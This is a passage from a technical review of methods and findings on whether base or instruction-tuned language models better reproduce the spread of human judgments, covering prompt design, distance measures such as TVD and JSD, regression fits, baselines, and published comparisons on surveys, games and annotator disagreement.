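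A milder preference for the letter A can also inflate the spread. Suppose a model would favour yes by 9 to 1, or 90%, based on the question alone, and that labelling an answer A multiplies its odds by 20. If A means yes, the odds of yes are 180 to 1, or 99.4%. If A means no, they are 9 to 20, or 31%. The two percentages average 65%, which makes the model look far less certain than it is. The geometric mean of the odds, √(180 × 0.45) = 9, recovers the original 90%, provided the preference is equally strong in both orders.

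Using "yes" and "no" as the answers instead of option letters avoids bias toward a letter, but a model may also be biased toward the word "yes". Changing the order of the options doesn't correct for that. Items that clearly fall outside the category can reveal this bias, since a model strongly biased toward "yes" would tend to say that an apartment is a vehicle.

### Chat templates and the crossed design

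Developers train a tuned model to reply inside a chat template, while a base model normally continues plain text. Giving each model its usual format seems fair, but any difference could then come from the format. Giving both the same format puts one of them at a disadvantage. Shapira and colleagues therefore tested every combination:

| | Plain text | Chat template |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Usual format | Control |
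| Tuned model | Control | Usual format |

Each column compares the two models in the same format, and each row shows how much the format matters for one model. All four versions end in the same unfinished JSON, so each model has the same decision to fill in. Base models predicted people's choices better in either format when both models used it, though by a smaller margin than when each model used its usual format.

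Shapira and colleagues also excluded a pair of models from a type of game if either model put less than 80% of its probability, on average, on valid decisions. They considered the normalised figures unreliable below that level. A model can meet this threshold on average and still put very little probability on valid decisions for some questions, so it helps to check each question too.

A second filter removed pairs in which neither model's predictions correlated at 0.3 or higher with people's decisions. The two filters left 235 of a possible 480 comparisons across four types of game. The second filter makes sense for deciding which model predicts better. But it is better to leave it out of a study of borderline cases, because it could remove exactly those pairs in which both models fail to reproduce people's disagreement.

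### A recommended protocol

For a comparison of base and tuned models on borderline cases, these sources support the following procedure:

1. Use a base model and a tuned model descended from it, both with full access to token probabilities. Include clear members and clear non-members along with the borderline items.
2. Ask both models for a verdict, in the wording that people saw and without a persona. End the prompt so that the next token has to be an answer.
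3. Run each model in plain text and in the tuned model's chat template.
4. Record the total probability on valid answers before normalising. Exclude pairs below 80% on average, and flag any single item below that level.
5. If a base model needs worked examples to reach 80%, give both models the same ones. Take them from unrelated concepts and vary which answer comes last.
6. Put the answers in every order. Report the result for each order as well as the average, so that a preference for a letter can't pass for doubt.
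7. Collect at least 100 full replies per item from the tuned model at a temperature of 1. Count refusals, and check whether the replies agree with the token probabilities.
8. Add a biased coin with stated odds, to see whether either model's token probabilities can match a known distribution.
9. In a separate run, ask both models how 100 people would answer. Compare forecasts only with forecasts, and give a base model worked examples if it doesn't produce usable percentages without them.

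## Scoring spread and boundary separately

The protocol yields three percentages for every item: the share of people who say yes, and the probability of yes from each model. Researchers often condense the gaps between them into one average, but a model that is too certain can get the same average as one that is not certain enough. In this invented example, people and two models judge whether five things are fruits in the everyday sense:

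| Item | People: yes | Base model: yes | Tuned model: yes | Base model's distance | Tuned model's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plum | 95% | 70% | 99.9% | 0.25 | 0.049 |
| Coconut | 80% | 60% | 98% | 0.20 | 0.18 |
| Olive | 60% | 55% | 90% | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Pumpkin | 40% | 48% | 20% | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Carrot | 10% | 35% | 1% | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Mean | | | | 0.166 | 0.164 |

The two means are almost equal, but the base model is much closer to people's judgments on the olive and the pumpkin, where people disagree, while the tuned model is closer on the plum and the carrot, where most people agree.

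### Why accuracy misses a lost spread

The simplest score is accuracy against the majority label, the percentage of items on which a model favours the same answer as most people. Both models favour yes for the plum, coconut and olive and no for the pumpkin and carrot, as most people do, so both have an accuracy of 100%. Sharpening doesn't change the favoured answer, so accuracy stays the same however much spread the model loses.

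A majority label can also rest on a very small margin. In one ChaosNLI item, an elderly woman crafts a design on a loom, and people judged the statement that she is sewing. Thirty-five called it definitely correct, 34 definitely incorrect and 31 neither, so "definitely correct" became the right answer by one vote.

A predictor can identify the most common answer with perfect accuracy and still match the spread of people's answers poorly. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a 2010 survey in which Korean consumers chose among three brands of instant noodles under 12 different promotions. It compared the models with two artificial predictors. The first put all its probability on the brand that most people chose under each promotion. The second ignored the promotion and always gave the brands their overall shares. The second was much closer to people's answers, with a divergence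 of 0.074, compared with 0.216 for the first.

Calibration is a common alternative to accuracy, but it has the same flaw when researchers measure it against the majority label. It compares the probability a model gives its top answer, called its confidence, with how often that answer is right. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two after predictions are grouped by confidence. A model that gave each answer to the five items exactly as often as people do would have an average confidence of 77% and an accuracy of 100%, for an error of 0.23. The tuned model's error is only 0.07, so it scores better than an exact match would.

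Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, found the same problem in ChaosNLI. A predictor that reproduced people's answers exactly had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa, a 2019 language model they had trained to classify these items. Raising RoBERTa's temperature to 2 cut its calibration error to 0.03, but its average distance from people's answers fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

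### Three measures of distance

As a formula, the total variation distance (TVD) between people's response distribution, P, and a model's, Q, is:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

The sum runs over the possible answers. With only yes and no, TVD is the gap between the two shares of yes, as in the table. With more answers, it is the largest gap between the two distributions in the probability of any set of answers. Every percentage point has equal weight, so a shift from 60% to 55% counts as much as one from 6% to 1%.

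Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with the average of the two, M = ½(P + Q):

JSD(P, Q) = ½ D_KL(P ‖ M) + ½ D_KL(Q ‖ M), where D_KL(P ‖ M) = Σ pᵢ · log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ)

Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) also runs from 0 to 1, but it penalises errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. The tuned model differs from people by 9 points on the carrot and 20 on the pumpkin, yet the JSDs are almost the same, 0.032 and 0.035. A model scores better on JSD if it keeps some probability on a rare answer. Some researchers report the square root of JSD, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which gives larger numbers for the same data.

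The choice between the two measures can change which model scores better. On the five items, the tuned model has a very slightly lower mean TVD, but the base model has a lower mean JSD (0.039 compared with 0.050). The measures usually agree, however. Hu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between them across a group of tuned models. They preferred TVD partly because it is easier to interpret. They also rejected plain Kullback–Leibler divergence from people to the model, which becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone chose.

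Their SimBench score converts TVD into an improvement over a uniform guess, U, which gives every answer the same probability:

S = 100 × (1 − TVD(P, Q) / TVD(P, U))

A perfect match scores 100, a uniform guess scores 0, and anything further from people than the uniform guess scores below 0. This formula is unstable for a single item. On the olive, a uniform guess is only 0.10 away from people, so the tuned model would score −200. If an item split people exactly in half, the formula would divide by zero. Hu and colleagues therefore divide each item's TVD by the average TVD of the uniform guess over the whole dataset.

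That average is 0.27 for the five items, so the base and tuned models both score 39. The change also means that a uniform guess scores 0 only on average. It scores 63 on the olive, because its distance of 0.10 is well below 0.27, and −67 on the plum. Researchers who apply the score only to contested questions need to report what a uniform guess would score on them.

### Slope and intercept

Entropy shows directly whether a model has too much or too little spread. Over the five items, it averages 0.68 bits for people, 0.96 for the base model and 0.28 for the tuned model. But a boundary shift can leave entropy unchanged, as in the earlier olive example.

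A straight-line fit can measure both changes at once. The first step is to convert each share of yes, p, to log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

An even split has log-odds of 0, 60% yes has 0.41, and 95% yes has 2.94. The second step is to fit a line by ordinary least squares, with one point per item:

logit(model) = a + b × logit(people)

A model that matched people on every item would have a slope b of 1 and an intercept a of 0. The model is sharper than people if the slope is above 1 and flatter if it is below 1. The intercept is the model's log-odds of yes for an item that divides people equally, so the model leans towards yes if the intercept is positive.

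| | Slope b | Intercept a |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect match with people | 1 | 0 |
| Base model | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Tuned model | 2.3 | 0.42 |

The base model's slope is well below people's, and tuning raises it about eightfold, to well above people's. The mean distances did not show this difference.

The tuned model's intercept of 0.42 means that it would give about 60% yes on an item that divides people equally. A model's boundary is −a/b, the point on people's scale where the model itself is evenly split. For the tuned model that point is −0.18, which corresponds to an item that about 45% of people accept. This is only a slight shift, and a real study would need many more than five items to establish it, because the standard error of the intercept here is 0.34.

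The intercept detects a shift only if most items move in the same direction. Suppose the tuned model swapped its answers for the olive and the pumpkin, giving the olive 20% and the pumpkin 90%. It would then exclude the olive, which most people call a fruit, and include the pumpkin, which most people don't. Yet the intercept would rise only to 0.50, and the slope would fall only to 2.1. The change would be clear in the residuals (each item's log-odds minus the fitted value), which would go from +0.8 to −2.7 for the olive and from −0.9 to +2.6 for the pumpkin. Researchers should therefore report the items with the largest residuals along with a and b.

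Residuals also help show whether a straight line fits well. In the original example, the tuned model is above the line on the olive and below it on the pumpkin, so it changes from no to yes more abruptly around the boundary than a slope of 2.3 suggests. Clear items such as the plum and carrot have the most influence on the slope, so fitting the contested items separately is also useful. If everyone gives the same answer to an item, its log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a vote to each answer before calculating the shares. Sampling error in people's shares biases the slope towards 0, though only slightly with 100 answers per item and a wide range of items.

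With two answers, sampling at a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T, so sampling from people's own distribution at a temperature of 0.43 would produce a slope of 2.3. Dividing the tuned model's log-odds by 2.3 would reduce the mean distance between it and people from 0.164 to 0.05. For the base model, dividing by 0.28 would reduce it from 0.166 to 0.02. Most of the error in this example therefore comes from the tuned model being too sharp and the base model being too flat.

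Real models can be harder to correct. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, tried adjusting the temperature of a small tuned model, Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, to match American opinion surveys. Jo measured the mismatch with Wasserstein distance, which also takes into account how far apart the answers are on a scale. The best single temperature reduced the average distance from 0.22 to 0.17. Choosing the best temperature separately for each question, with people's answers already known, reduced it only to 0.11. Temperature can't change the order of a model's preferences, so if a model favours the wrong answer, temperature can only make it less sure.

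### The flat guess

A model that always answers 50% yes can score very well when tested only on contested items, although it does badly on clear ones. It would be 0.10 away from people on both the olive and the pumpkin, while the tuned model's average distance on those two items is 0.25. A claim that a base model matches people on contested items therefore needs evidence that the model is doing more than always answering 50%.

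The problem occurs in real data too. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues re-examined opinion surveys in which base models had appeared to be most aligned with lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Catholic Americans. Of the income, political and religious groups in those surveys, these gave the answers closest to uniform, so any model with nearly uniform answers would appear to represent them best, whatever text it had learned from. GPT-4 matched census data best among the models they tested, but even its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform guess on only 6 of 25 questions.

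The first control is to score a uniform guess on the same items as the models. Wu and colleagues compare the full uniform distribution with people's answers, instead of drawing random answers and averaging their distances. On the olive, the uniform distribution has a TVD of 0.10, but definite yes or no answers drawn at random average 0.50, a baseline almost any model could beat.

Stronger baselines use a little information about people. Moon and colleagues' pooled baseline gives every item people's overall share of yes, which is 57% in the fruit example. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) uses a baseline for exam questions that gives the correct answer the same raised probability every time and divides the rest equally. Only a few very large models beat it significantly, and only on one group of questions. For borderline cases, the equivalent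 is to give the majority answer a fixed probability, such as 80%. The results for the five fruits are:

| Predictor | Mean TVD, all five items | Mean TVD, olive and pumpkin | Slope b | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.166 | 0.065 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| Tuned model | 0.164 | 0.25 | 2.3 | 0.93 |
| Always 50% yes | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0 | undefined |
| Always 57% yes | 0.256 | 0.10 | 0 | undefined |
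| Always 80% for the majority answer | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.87 |

The last predictor has the lowest mean distance, although it treats the olive and the plum alike. A low mean distance is therefore weak evidence that a model distinguishes contested cases from clear ones.

Correlation across items tests that more directly. It measures whether a model gives higher probabilities of yes to the items that more people accept. A flat guess never varies, so its correlation is undefined. The base model's correlation of 0.99 shows it orders the fruits almost exactly as people do, even though its probabilities are all too close to 50%. But sharpening barely changes the correlation, and a uniform lean towards yes doesn't change it at all, so correlation can't replace the slope and intercept.

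Another control is to shuffle each model's probabilities among the possible answers. This keeps the spread the same but removes any information about which answer is which. Sorensen and colleagues did this in *Position* with questions from international opinion surveys. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and the answers of Americans, the Jensen-Shannon distances were:

| | Original | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
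| Base model | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Tuned model | 0.56 | 0.66 |

Both models did worse after shuffling, so both had some information about which answers people prefer. But the base model's lead was 0.13 before shuffling and 0.15 after, so its wider spread alone could account for the lead. The fruit example works the same way, since swapping yes and no at random would increase the average distance on the olive and pumpkin from 0.065 to 0.10 for the base model and from 0.25 to 0.35 for the tuned model.

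### The human ceiling

Two groups of people would not give identical answers, so researchers also need to know how well a perfect model could do. They can split the people at random into two halves, calculate each half's share of yes for every item, and correlate the two sets of shares. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), which compares computational models of cognition with people, averages this correlation over 20 random splits and shows it as a ceiling. It also gives a formula for correcting a model's correlation for noise:

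corrected r = r(model, people) / √(r(model, model) × r(people, people))

Here r(model, model) and r(people, people) are the split-half correlations. Token probabilities involve no random sampling, so for them r(model, model) is 1.

Splitting 100 people leaves only 50 in each half, which makes their answers look less reliable than those of the full group. *The Grounding Gap* (2026), a comparison of how people and models understand abstract words, corrects for this with the Spearman–Brown formula:

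r_full = 2 × r_split / (1 + r_split)

A split-half correlation of 0.80 implies an expected correlation of 0.89 between two separate groups of 100 people. *The Grounding Gap* treats 0.89 as the highest correlation a noiseless model could be expected to reach. But the noise-correction formula gives a limit of 0.94, the square root of 0.89, because only the human data contain sampling noise.

The ceiling depends heavily on which items researchers include. If the true shares of yes were spread evenly between 40% and 60%, and 100 people judged each item, even a perfect model would correlate with the survey results at only about 0.76. Researchers therefore need to calculate the ceiling separately for contested items, or they may mistake noise in the survey for model error.

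Distances need a similar reference point. To approximate the best score a model could realistically get, Baan and colleagues drew 20 of the 100 answers to each ChaosNLI item and scored them against all 100. Because the 20 are among the 100, the match looks a little closer than it would with new people, so a second group of people is a cleaner comparison. *Lost in Inference* (2024) shows that models on ChaosNLI are closer to people's answers than chance is, but much further from them than people are from one another.

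## What comparisons have found on opinions, moral dilemmas and inference

Most comparisons of base and tuned models use opinion surveys, games or moral choices rather than questions about categories. Base models usually come closer to people's answers on questions where people disagree. But base models often spread their answers more evenly across the options than people do, and evenly spread answers score well on those questions. The larger tuned models do better on questions where people mostly agree.

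### Opinion surveys

In *Position*, Sorensen and colleagues compared models on 741 questions from international opinion surveys. They put three example questions with randomly chosen answers before each question, and averaged the token probabilities over five such prompts. The table gives each model's Jensen-Shannon distance from Americans' answers, first as measured and then with the model's probabilities shuffled among the answers. Alpaca and Tulu are tuned versions of Meta's first Llama model.

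| Base model → tuned model | Base | Tuned | Base, shuffled | Tuned, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Alpaca | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Llama → Tulu | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B → Chat | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B → Chat | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 7B → IT | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| davinci-002 → GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.59 |

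Every base model gave answers closer to Americans' than its tuned version did, and the same was true for Japanese and German answers. On 120 personality statements, such as "Make friends easily", the one exception was GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose distance of 0.44 was smaller than davinci-002's 0.60. Sorensen and colleagues could not confirm that OpenAI had built GPT-3.5 Turbo from davinci-002, so that pair is weak evidence about tuning.

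The other pairs show the same pattern as Llama 2 7B. Shuffling did not reduce the base model's lead in any row, so spread alone could explain that lead. In four of the six rows, the base model with shuffled answers was still closer to Americans than the tuned model with unshuffled answers. Shuffling made the tuned models worse by 0.09 to 0.17 and the base models by 0.07 to 0.14, so both kinds also had some information about people's preferences.

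The base models spread their answers more evenly than Americans did, while most of the tuned models concentrated theirs more. The average entropy of Americans' answers was 0.99, compared with 1.19 to 1.40 for the base models and 0.51 to 0.81 for the tuned models, apart from Alpaca at 1.15. Jensen-Shannon distance penalises too little spread more heavily than too much.

### A wider range of questions

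The later paper *Spectrum Tuning* repeated the comparison with newer models. Sorensen and colleagues used six datasets of people's answers and one artificial task, in which a model has to match the odds of drawing each kind of item from an urn. They read token probabilities from both models in each pair and gave no worked examples. Each cell shows the Jensen-Shannon divergence of the base model, then that of the tuned model:

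| Dataset | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality statements | 0.126 / 0.347 | 0.093 / 0.405 | 0.087 / 0.131 |
| Film reviews | 0.032 / 0.134 | 0.028 / 0.122 | 0.035 / 0.086 |
| Interest in books | 0.063 / 0.328 | 0.088 / 0.344 | 0.061 / 0.247 |
| International opinion surveys | 0.094 / 0.270 | 0.088 / 0.274 | 0.108 / 0.163 |
| Political opinions | 0.147 / 0.436 | 0.127 / 0.434 | 0.155 / 0.242 |
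| Number game | 0.049 / 0.138 | 0.043 / 0.131 | 0.060 / 0.094 |
| Urn (no people) | 0.071 / 0.185 | 0.059 / 0.198 | 0.124 / 0.086 |

The tuned model was further than the base model from people's responses in all 18 comparisons that involved people. It did better than the base model only with Llama on the urn task, which did not involve people. Averaged over the six human datasets, the divergence roughly doubled with tuning for Llama and more than tripled for Gemma and Qwen.

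The number game is the closest of these tasks to a borderline case. People see some numbers that fit a hidden rule and judge whether another number fits it too. Several rules usually fit the numbers shown, so people can disagree without anyone making a mistake. Tuning raised the divergence on this task as well, from 0.043 to 0.131 for Qwen.

Both models answered the same question by the same method, so the difference can't come from comparing one model's verdict with the other's forecast. The comparison is still weakened by the base models putting only about half of their probability on valid answers, well below the 80% that Shapira and colleagues require.

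The effect of tuning also varies between developers on factual questions. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, sampled ten answers to each question and counted how often all ten were essentially the same. This happened on 1% of questions for the base version of Qwen3 14B and 28.5% for the tuned version. The figure was 5.5% for a tuned Llama with 3 billion parameters and 1% for a tuned Mistral with 7 billion. Liu did not compare the answers with people's, so it is unclear whether giving less varied answers made the models less like people.

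### Consensus and disagreement in SimBench

SimBench allows a more direct test of whether the effect of tuning depends on how much people disagree. Hu and colleagues grouped its questions by normalised entropy, the entropy of people's answers divided by the maximum possible for that number of answer options. For each group, they calculated the average change in SimBench score from base to tuned model across 13 pairs.

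On questions where people agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, reached zero at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, and then became a loss. The correlation between the entropy of people's answers and the gain from tuning was −0.94.

For a yes-or-no question, a normalised entropy of 0.8 means a split of about 76 to 24. The olive question's 60–40 split has a normalised entropy of 0.97, well inside the range where base models do better. The crossover is an average over questions with different numbers of answers, so it may be at a different point for questions about categories.

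The correlation is so strong partly because it is between averages over many questions. Results on single questions are much less predictable. In a regression on 207,837 individual results, human entropy, the dataset and the model together explained only 17% of the variation in total variation distance.

Hu and colleagues' overall scores, which average over all levels of disagreement, depend strongly on size (a score of 0 matches a uniform guess):

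| Pair | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 8.8 | −12.0 | −20.9 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.7 | −1.9 | −1.3 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.6 | −21.4 | −23.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.8 | 6.4 | −2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.1 | −0.2 | −4.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.7 | 18.6 | +11.0 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 13.8 | 9.6 | −4.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.9 | 20.8 | +8.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5.5 | 18.3 | +12.8 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 15.9 | 18.3 | +2.4 |
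| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.3 | 23.8 | +11.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.2 | 16.6 | +15.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.3 | 27.6 | +14.3 |

Tuning lowered the score of every model with fewer than 10 billion parameters and raised the scores of all but one of the larger models. The best base model, OLMo 2 32B, scored 15.9. The best tuned models were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 40.8, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 34.6. Neither has a public base version, so we can't tell from these scores how much of their success comes from tuning. None of the models tested is newer than spring 2025.

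How can tuning help overall and still do harm where people disagree? Hu and colleagues looked for an answer with a mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through an intermediate variable from the rest. Here the intermediate variable is the entropy of the model's answers. The analysis has three steps:

1. A first regression estimates how tuning changes the model's entropy, with the dataset, the model family and the entropy of people's answers held constant. Tuning lowers the model's normalised entropy by 0.11.
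2. A second regression estimates how the model's entropy affects its score, with tuning held constant. Going from an entropy of 0 to 1 adds 15.6 points.
3. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect of tuning through lost entropy, which is −1.74 points. Whatever else tuning does adds 6.46 points, the direct effect. The total is a gain of 4.72.

Hu and colleagues attribute the direct effect mainly to better instruction following. But only the tuned models stated percentages, so the direct effect also includes any benefit from the difference in method.

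The −1.74 figure therefore measures how much entropy tuned models' forecasts of a group's answers have lost. The models' own verdicts have probably lost more. The second regression also assumes that more entropy helps equally on every question, but extra entropy should help on questions where people disagree and hurt where they agree.

Centaur-70B, a Llama 3.1 base model further trained on psychology experiments, did better as people's disagreement grew, like a base model. It scored 8.5 overall, compared with 1.2 for its base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version.

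### How much of the lead could be flat guessing

A model that always guessed uniformly, giving every answer equal probability, would also match people more closely as they disagreed more. For a yes-or-no question, its distance from people's answers falls from 0.5 when they all agree to 0 when they split evenly. In Hu and colleagues' regression, the base models' distance fell by 0.25 over that range, while the tuned models' distance rose by 0.10. Base models' better results on contested questions are therefore partly what uniform guessing would produce.

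Some of the base models did little better than a uniform guess overall. On questions put to whole populations, the average total variation distances were:

| Predictor | Distance from people |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.335 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.331 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, base (the best base model) | 0.268 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, tuned (the best tuned model) | 0.197 |

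The best base model's answers were 20% closer to people's than the uniform guess was, so they contained some information about how people answer. But these averages include questions on which people agree, so they don't show whether base models beat a uniform guess where people disagree. Testing that would require a separate uniform baseline for each level of disagreement, ideally alongside a shuffled version of each base model. Sorensen and colleagues' shuffled results from 2024 suggest that much of the lead would remain after shuffling.

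There is stronger evidence that tuned models put too much probability on too few answers to contested questions. They did worse on these questions even when Hu and colleagues asked them to predict a group's answers, which explicitly let them report a split.

### Games and lotteries

Correlation can test whether base models have information that flat guessing can't supply. Shapira and colleagues used it to compare their 120 pairs on 10,050 decisions from multi-round games. People had to decide, for example, whether to accept an offer for dividing some money, or whether to buy from a seller who might be lying about quality. In each pair, the model whose probabilities correlated better with the decisions won. Shapira and colleagues also tested the pairs on single-round games and on choices between two lotteries.

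| Task | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining, several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion, several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation, several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Matrix games, repeated | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games, one round | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons on games with several rounds, a ratio of almost ten to one. The ratio fell to about five to one when both models were given the same format, whether plain text or the chat template. When the prompt asked what a human would do, base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

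The results reversed for single decisions, with tuned models winning in all 12 types of one-round game. They also won more often in the first round of the longer games, by 61 to 32 in bargaining, but lost by 82 to 4 from the second round onwards.

Shapira and colleagues explain this as a bias towards how people ought to act. People's choices in the one-round games correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium, the standard game-theoretic solution, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Tuned models followed the equilibrium more closely than base models did, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28. Over several rounds, people bluff, retaliate and build reputations, so the equilibrium predicts their choices less well. The tuned models' success on one-round games also makes it unlikely that tuning simply damages a model's general abilities.

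A question about an olive is more like the lotteries than the long games, because many people answer the same self-contained question. The lottery results are therefore evidence against any general claim that base models predict people better. But correlation barely changes when a model's probabilities become more extreme, so a tuned model could have the higher correlation on the lotteries and still give 1% to an option that 40% of people chose.

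For the same reason, sharpening alone is unlikely to explain the base models' lead in the long games. In bargaining, the median gap in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. Tuning seems to have changed which decisions the models predicted.

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) argues against the idea that tuned models only appear less human because they are more deterministic. Making a model more deterministic doesn't change its favoured answer, so if that were the only change, its accuracy at predicting people's behaviour should stay the same or improve. The paper measured fit by the probability that models gave to people's actual behaviour, and base models did better in almost every direct comparison. The average standardised difference was small, at 0.11 for instruction-tuned models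 and 0.14 for reasoning models.

In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen and colleagues showed models a description and some earlier examples, often one person's previous answers, and had them predict the next one. Instruction tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in 7. On ordinary tests of ability with the same kind of prompt, it raised accuracy in 8 of 24 comparisons and lowered it in 2. So the tuned models could still learn from examples, but they were often worse at using them to predict a particular person or an unfamiliar source.

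The loss was often modest. On the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs, tuning lowered Gemma's accuracy only from 42.1% to 40.4%. Its calibration error rose much more, from 0.015 to 0.223. This measure compares the model's confidence with the answer each person gave, rather than with a majority label, so it doesn't reward false certainty. Llama was again less affected, and its tuned version was better calibrated than its base version on four of five datasets.

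### Advice on everyday dilemmas

Many recent studies test only tuned models, so they can show how much a tuned model differs from people but not how much of the difference comes from tuning. The largest such study covered here is *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, by Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026). They wrote 2,262 scenarios in which someone asks for advice on a choice between two options, such as confronting a colleague or letting the matter go. For each scenario, ten people chose the option they thought was better. The researchers instructed 25 models to commit to one option, sampled 20 free-form replies from each at a temperature of 1, and used another model to record which option each reply recommended.

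The gap between models and people was largest where people were most divided. When people split evenly, many models recommended the same option almost every time, putting them nearly 50 percentage points from the human share, the largest gap possible for an even split. On average, more than 91% of a model's replies to these scenarios agreed with each other. Choosing at random with equal odds would have produced about 59% agreement across 20 replies.

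Different models also tended to favour the same option. Taubenfeld and colleagues took one reply from each of ten models from different families, and agreement never fell below 83%, compared with about 62% for ten independent coin flips. A user who asks another assistant for a second opinion would therefore often get the same advice.

With only ten people per scenario, some scenarios that split 5–5 would lean clearly one way in a larger sample. That can't explain the uniformity of the models' replies, which doesn't depend on the human data. The instruction to commit also ruled out replies such as "it depends", but a model could still have chosen different options in different replies.

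In some cases, models differed from people in which answer they favored rather than in how much their answers varied. In one, a manager who was as frightened of layoffs as the team asked whether to admit it. Nine out of ten people advised hiding the fear, while Claude Sonnet 4 advised admitting it. Even some of the strongest models went against a clear human consensus in 15–20% of such cases. Only a comparison with base models could show whether tuning produced this preference for openness. If it did, the change would be closer to a boundary shift than to sharpening.

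Recommending an action also differs from judging a case. An adviser can recognise that a dilemma is closely balanced and still have good reason to give everyone the same recommendation. Taubenfeld and colleagues accept this, and present their comparison as a diagnosis rather than a target for assistants to meet.

### Reasoning models and annotators

In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 models, which write out long reasoning, with preference-tuned models built on the same base models. The models ranged from 8 to 671 billion parameters. The researchers used the R1 series to represent training with verifiable rewards, but DeepSeek trained only the largest R1 model directly in that way and trained the smaller ones to imitate its output.

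The models predicted what share of annotators would apply a label, such as whether a post was hate speech, expressed a positive emotion, or was the more helpful of two chatbot replies. For each of five datasets, Ni and colleagues made a random set of 1,000 items and a contested set of 200, in which between a third and a half of the annotators held the minority view. The reasoning models came closer to people in 18% of 50 matched comparisons on the contested items, and in 62% on the random items.

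Averaging the published distances for the contested items over the five datasets gives a more mixed result:

| Model and method | No worked examples | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Preference-tuned, answers at once | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| Preference-tuned, reasons first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| Reasoning model | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Preference-tuned models did best when the prompt told them to reason first. Without worked examples, the reasoning models did slightly better than preference-tuned models that answered immediately. Reasoning before answering therefore does not in itself harm performance. Forcing the reasoning models to think longer rarely made a significant difference.

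All six averages are worse than a constant guess of 50% would be. At least a third of people chose the minority answer on each of these items, so a guess of 50% is never more than 0.167 from the share of people who gave either answer.

To find out why the reasoning models did worse, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek's preference-tuned model V3 gave different forecasts. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's output discussed how people's backgrounds might differ. A model that reasons like R1 would tend to miss disagreement caused by vagueness, since people can read the same guideline and still classify borderline cases differently.

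SimBench also found little benefit from more reasoning. When Hu and colleagues let Claude 3.7 Sonnet use up to 4,000 tokens to reason, its score fell from 40.8 to 39.5. More reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini from 27.8 to 29.0. Neither experiment included base models.

### Moral choices, inference and missing base models

The best SimBench models did worse on moral dilemmas from the Moral Machine, a website that collects people's choices about whom to save in an accident, than on questions about opinions and attitudes. They often did worse than a uniform guess at predicting how funny people find jokes and whether people agree with cynical or conspiratorial statements. Hu and colleagues suggest that tuning may discourage models from expressing such views, even when simulating people who hold them.

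Measuring tuning's effect on moral choices is difficult because base and tuned models suit different prompts. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) examines whether a model acts on its own moral judgment when it has an incentive not to. It compared the base and tuned versions of OLMo 3 in the only format both could use, a plain-text scenario with the options in eight different orders. The incentive widened the base model's gap between judgment and action by 0.017. But plain text misrepresented the tuned model, so the paper reports the base figure only as a description, not as part of a valid comparison. It also found that preference tuning made the model slightly more likely to choose the advantageous option when nothing was at stake.

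Other researchers avoid the problem by leaving base models out. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) studies whether models would report a crime, depending on how serious it is and how close they are to the perpetrator. It tested instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of OLMo at two sizes, but not their base models. The stated reason is that a reliable test needs a model that follows instructions consistently. The study therefore lacks the comparison that could show what tuning changed, even though the Allen Institute publishes the base models.

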